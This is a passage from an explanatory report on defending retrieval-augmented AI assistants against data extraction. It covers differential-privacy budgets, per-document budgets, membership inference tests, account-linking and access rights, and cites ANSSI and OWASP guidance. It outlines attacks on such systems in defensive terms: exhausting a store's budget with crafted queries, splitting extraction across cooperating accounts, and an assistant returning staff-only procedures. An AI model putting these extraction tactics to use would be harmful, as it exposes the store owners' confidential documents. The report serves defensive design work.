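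| ε per answer | Total for 100 answers, simple addition | Total for 100 answers, tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 100 | 83.5 |
| 2 | 200 | 199.6 |

(The first tighter figure uses advanced composition with δ at 0.00001. The other two are Zhang's figures for the best possible bound, with δ at 0.000001.)

Most of the systems in Zhang's survey have published results at a privacy budget (ε) of about 5 to 10. In several of them that budget covers only one answer, so 100 answers at an ε of 10 add up to 1,000, which gives practically no privacy guarantee.

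One method of answering privately divides the fetched documents into groups and has the model propose the next word from each group separately. The system then releases the most popular proposal, with some randomness in the count so that no single document can decide the result. In the simplest version, every token uses part of the privacy budget, including those in continuations, so capping answer length strengthens the guarantee. Another version uses the budget only where the documents would change what the model would have written without them. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a different method, based on the observation that a few keywords are enough to answer most questions. Its system privately selects frequent keywords from several draft answers, then writes the final answer from those.

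**A budget for each document.** Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Private-RAG*, found a way to answer many questions without adding up the cost of all of them. Their system, MURAG, gives every document its own budget and charges it only when the document is relevant enough to a question. A document that has spent its budget drops out of all later searches. If each answer costs ε<sub>q</sub> and a document can take part in at most M answers, its total loss is at most

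M × ε<sub>q</sub>

regardless of how many questions anyone asks. The budget belongs to the document and not to the user, so ten cooperating accounts get no more out of it than one. None of the other three designs has this property.

Wu and colleagues tested MURAG with three small open models. On two sets of 100 general-knowledge questions, with a store of about 20 million Wikipedia documents, MURAG at a total ε of 10 usually answered better than the same model without documents. A system that added the full ε for every answer to the total needed a total above 1,000 to do as well. MURAG also beat the model without documents on 100 questions from patients, using a store of about 200,000 medical exchanges.

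Related questions were harder to handle because they need the same documents. On a set of 400 such questions, only 17.6% of the documents that MURAG retrieved were among the 50 most relevant. A variant that adjusts the relevance threshold for each question raised this share to 40.7% and gave clearly better answers.

In the main tests M was 1, so the system could use each document for only one answer. Zhang, a co-author of *Private-RAG*, later calculated that a document used for one question in a hundred has an even chance of being gone after about 70 questions. For a document used for a quarter of questions, the figure is under three. The boiler firm's note on its most common fault would be unavailable by the end of the first morning. Setting M to 5 made retrieval more accurate in Wu and colleagues' tests, but multiplied the total ε by five. They suggest saving earlier answers as source material,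 which uses no further privacy budget because those answers are already private.

An attacker who can't copy such a store could still make it unusable. With M at 1, 250 questions that each used four previously unused chunks would retire all 1,000 of the boiler firm's notes for every user. An operator would also need a limit on each account to stop one person from using up everyone's budget.

The privacy budget protects each document individually. If forty repair notes give the same pressure setting, a private answer can reveal it, since removing any one note would not change the answer. This is sensible for patients' records but doesn't stop a competitor from learning the firm's general methods. Strong privacy also makes answers less useful to honest users. If only one note records a faulty batch of valves at a housing association, the answer can hardly depend on that note, so it won't help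 the technician who needs it.

Related documents weaken the guarantee. Zhang points out that if a patient has 20 records, an ε of 10 per document limits the patient's total privacy loss only to 200. Showing users the original passages as citations breaks the guarantee, because a passage quoted word for word proves that it is in the store.

Wu and colleagues tested their system against membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a document tries to learn whether the store contains it. The attacker asked 30 questions about each document. The attack's score, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from about 0.6 without protection to about 0.5 with a total ε of 10. Zhang notes that an ε of 10 would in theory permit a score of 0.99995, so the guarantee does not ensure the low score, which is evidence only about this system on this store. The documents outside the store also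 came from a different population, which can distort such scores.

None of this measures how much an attacker could copy. Zhang's comparison of five private RAG systems lists membership tests for two and no attacks for another two. Only the fifth, DP-SynRAG, was tested for leakage over a long run, with a search for leaked names across 1,100 queries. It is also the only one that doesn't use the original documents at all when answering queries.

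DP-SynRAG uses its whole privacy budget once, to write an artificial collection with the general content of the original. As *ScoreShield* (2026) explains, searches and answers that draw only on such a collection use no more of the budget, so an operator can allow any number of them. Keeping the facts is difficult, however. When Wu and colleagues tried a different method of generating artificial documents, the answers were often worse than those of a model with no documents, even at an ε of 200. They suspect that the method reproduced the style and mix of the originals better than their factual content.

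### Linking accounts

The designs that count by account depend on how well the operator can tell which accounts belong together. Shared payment details, devices, network addresses and employers are clues, though none is conclusive. Staff at one hospital may share a network address, and an attacker can use a different address for each account.

An unusually small overlap between the exposure records of two busy accounts is another reason to look more closely at them. Two accounts that each received 100 of the boiler firm's 1,000 chunks at random would have about ten in common. Technicians should have more than that, because they all look up the common faults. Extractors who have divided the store between them would have fewer, because each repeated chunk uses up part of an account's allowance. However, two honest technicians who repair different products would also have a small overlap. A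 search found no test of this signal on RAG logs.

The operator can avoid some of the guesswork by setting a ceiling for a group it already knows. If the boiler firm serves contractors with 20 technicians each, it could allow each contractor 200 distinct chunks in total. This might be enough for honest work, because colleagues ask about many of the same faults. Separate ceilings of 100 for each technician would add up to 2,000 chunks, twice the whole store. The firm could also issue accounts only to registered technicians, which would hinder an attacker who needs ten accounts more than lowering the ceiling further would.

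All these records reveal something about the people using the assistant. A hospital's log of which doctor looked up which patient's notes is itself confidential, and attackers may want to steal it. Recording chunk identifiers without the wording of the questions reduces the harm, although anyone with access to the store can still work out what people asked about.

### Access rights

Access rights limit the chunks each account can retrieve, which leaves less to count. If the boiler firm lets technicians search only the notes for products they are certified to repair, and one certificate covers 150 chunks, ten accounts with that certificate can obtain 150 chunks between them instead of 1,000. To get the rest, the attacker would have to find people with other certificates. Access rights also work from the first query, whereas a ceiling or detector acts only after some text has leaked.

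The software has to check a user's permissions before it searches. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that documents the user may not read should have no influence on the search results. If the software searches everything and removes forbidden passages afterwards, it may return one passage instead of the usual four. The user can then infer that the store holds something relevant that they may not read, and honest users get a less complete answer than their permitted documents could have supported.

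Access rights help least when all users may see the same documents, as with a public support assistant. The operator can still keep internal procedures out of that assistant's store. In Quarkslab's test, the customer-facing assistant returned procedures intended only for support staff. If it had been unable to fetch them, no ceiling would have been needed to protect them.

### Official guidance

ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, published *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)* on 17 November 2026. The guide covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of RAG systems and how they access, select and use outside sources. The agency warns that attackers are already using some of the published attacks on RAG components.

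*Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), which ANSSI issued jointly with Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, recommends giving language-model systems only the access rights they need, making their decisions transparent and having people supervise critical ones. Participants in a crisis exercise described in ANSSI's *ANNEXE 2 AI Summit Exercise V1.0* considered continuous, real-time monitoring essential. They wanted it based on a complete map of the system, including any RAG component and the data that the models can reach. An exposure record would fit into such monitoring.

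OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, gives similar advice. In its 2025 list for language-model applications, it recommends document stores that enforce permissions and detailed logs of retrieval to address weaknesses in vectors and embeddings. It also recommends rate limits and quotas for each user to address unbounded consumption. Its 2026 list for AI agents adds the abuse of identities and privileges, which matters when an agent searches with broader rights than the person it is working for. Quotas limit how often someone can query the system, while retrieval logs can be used to cap how much of the store they receive.
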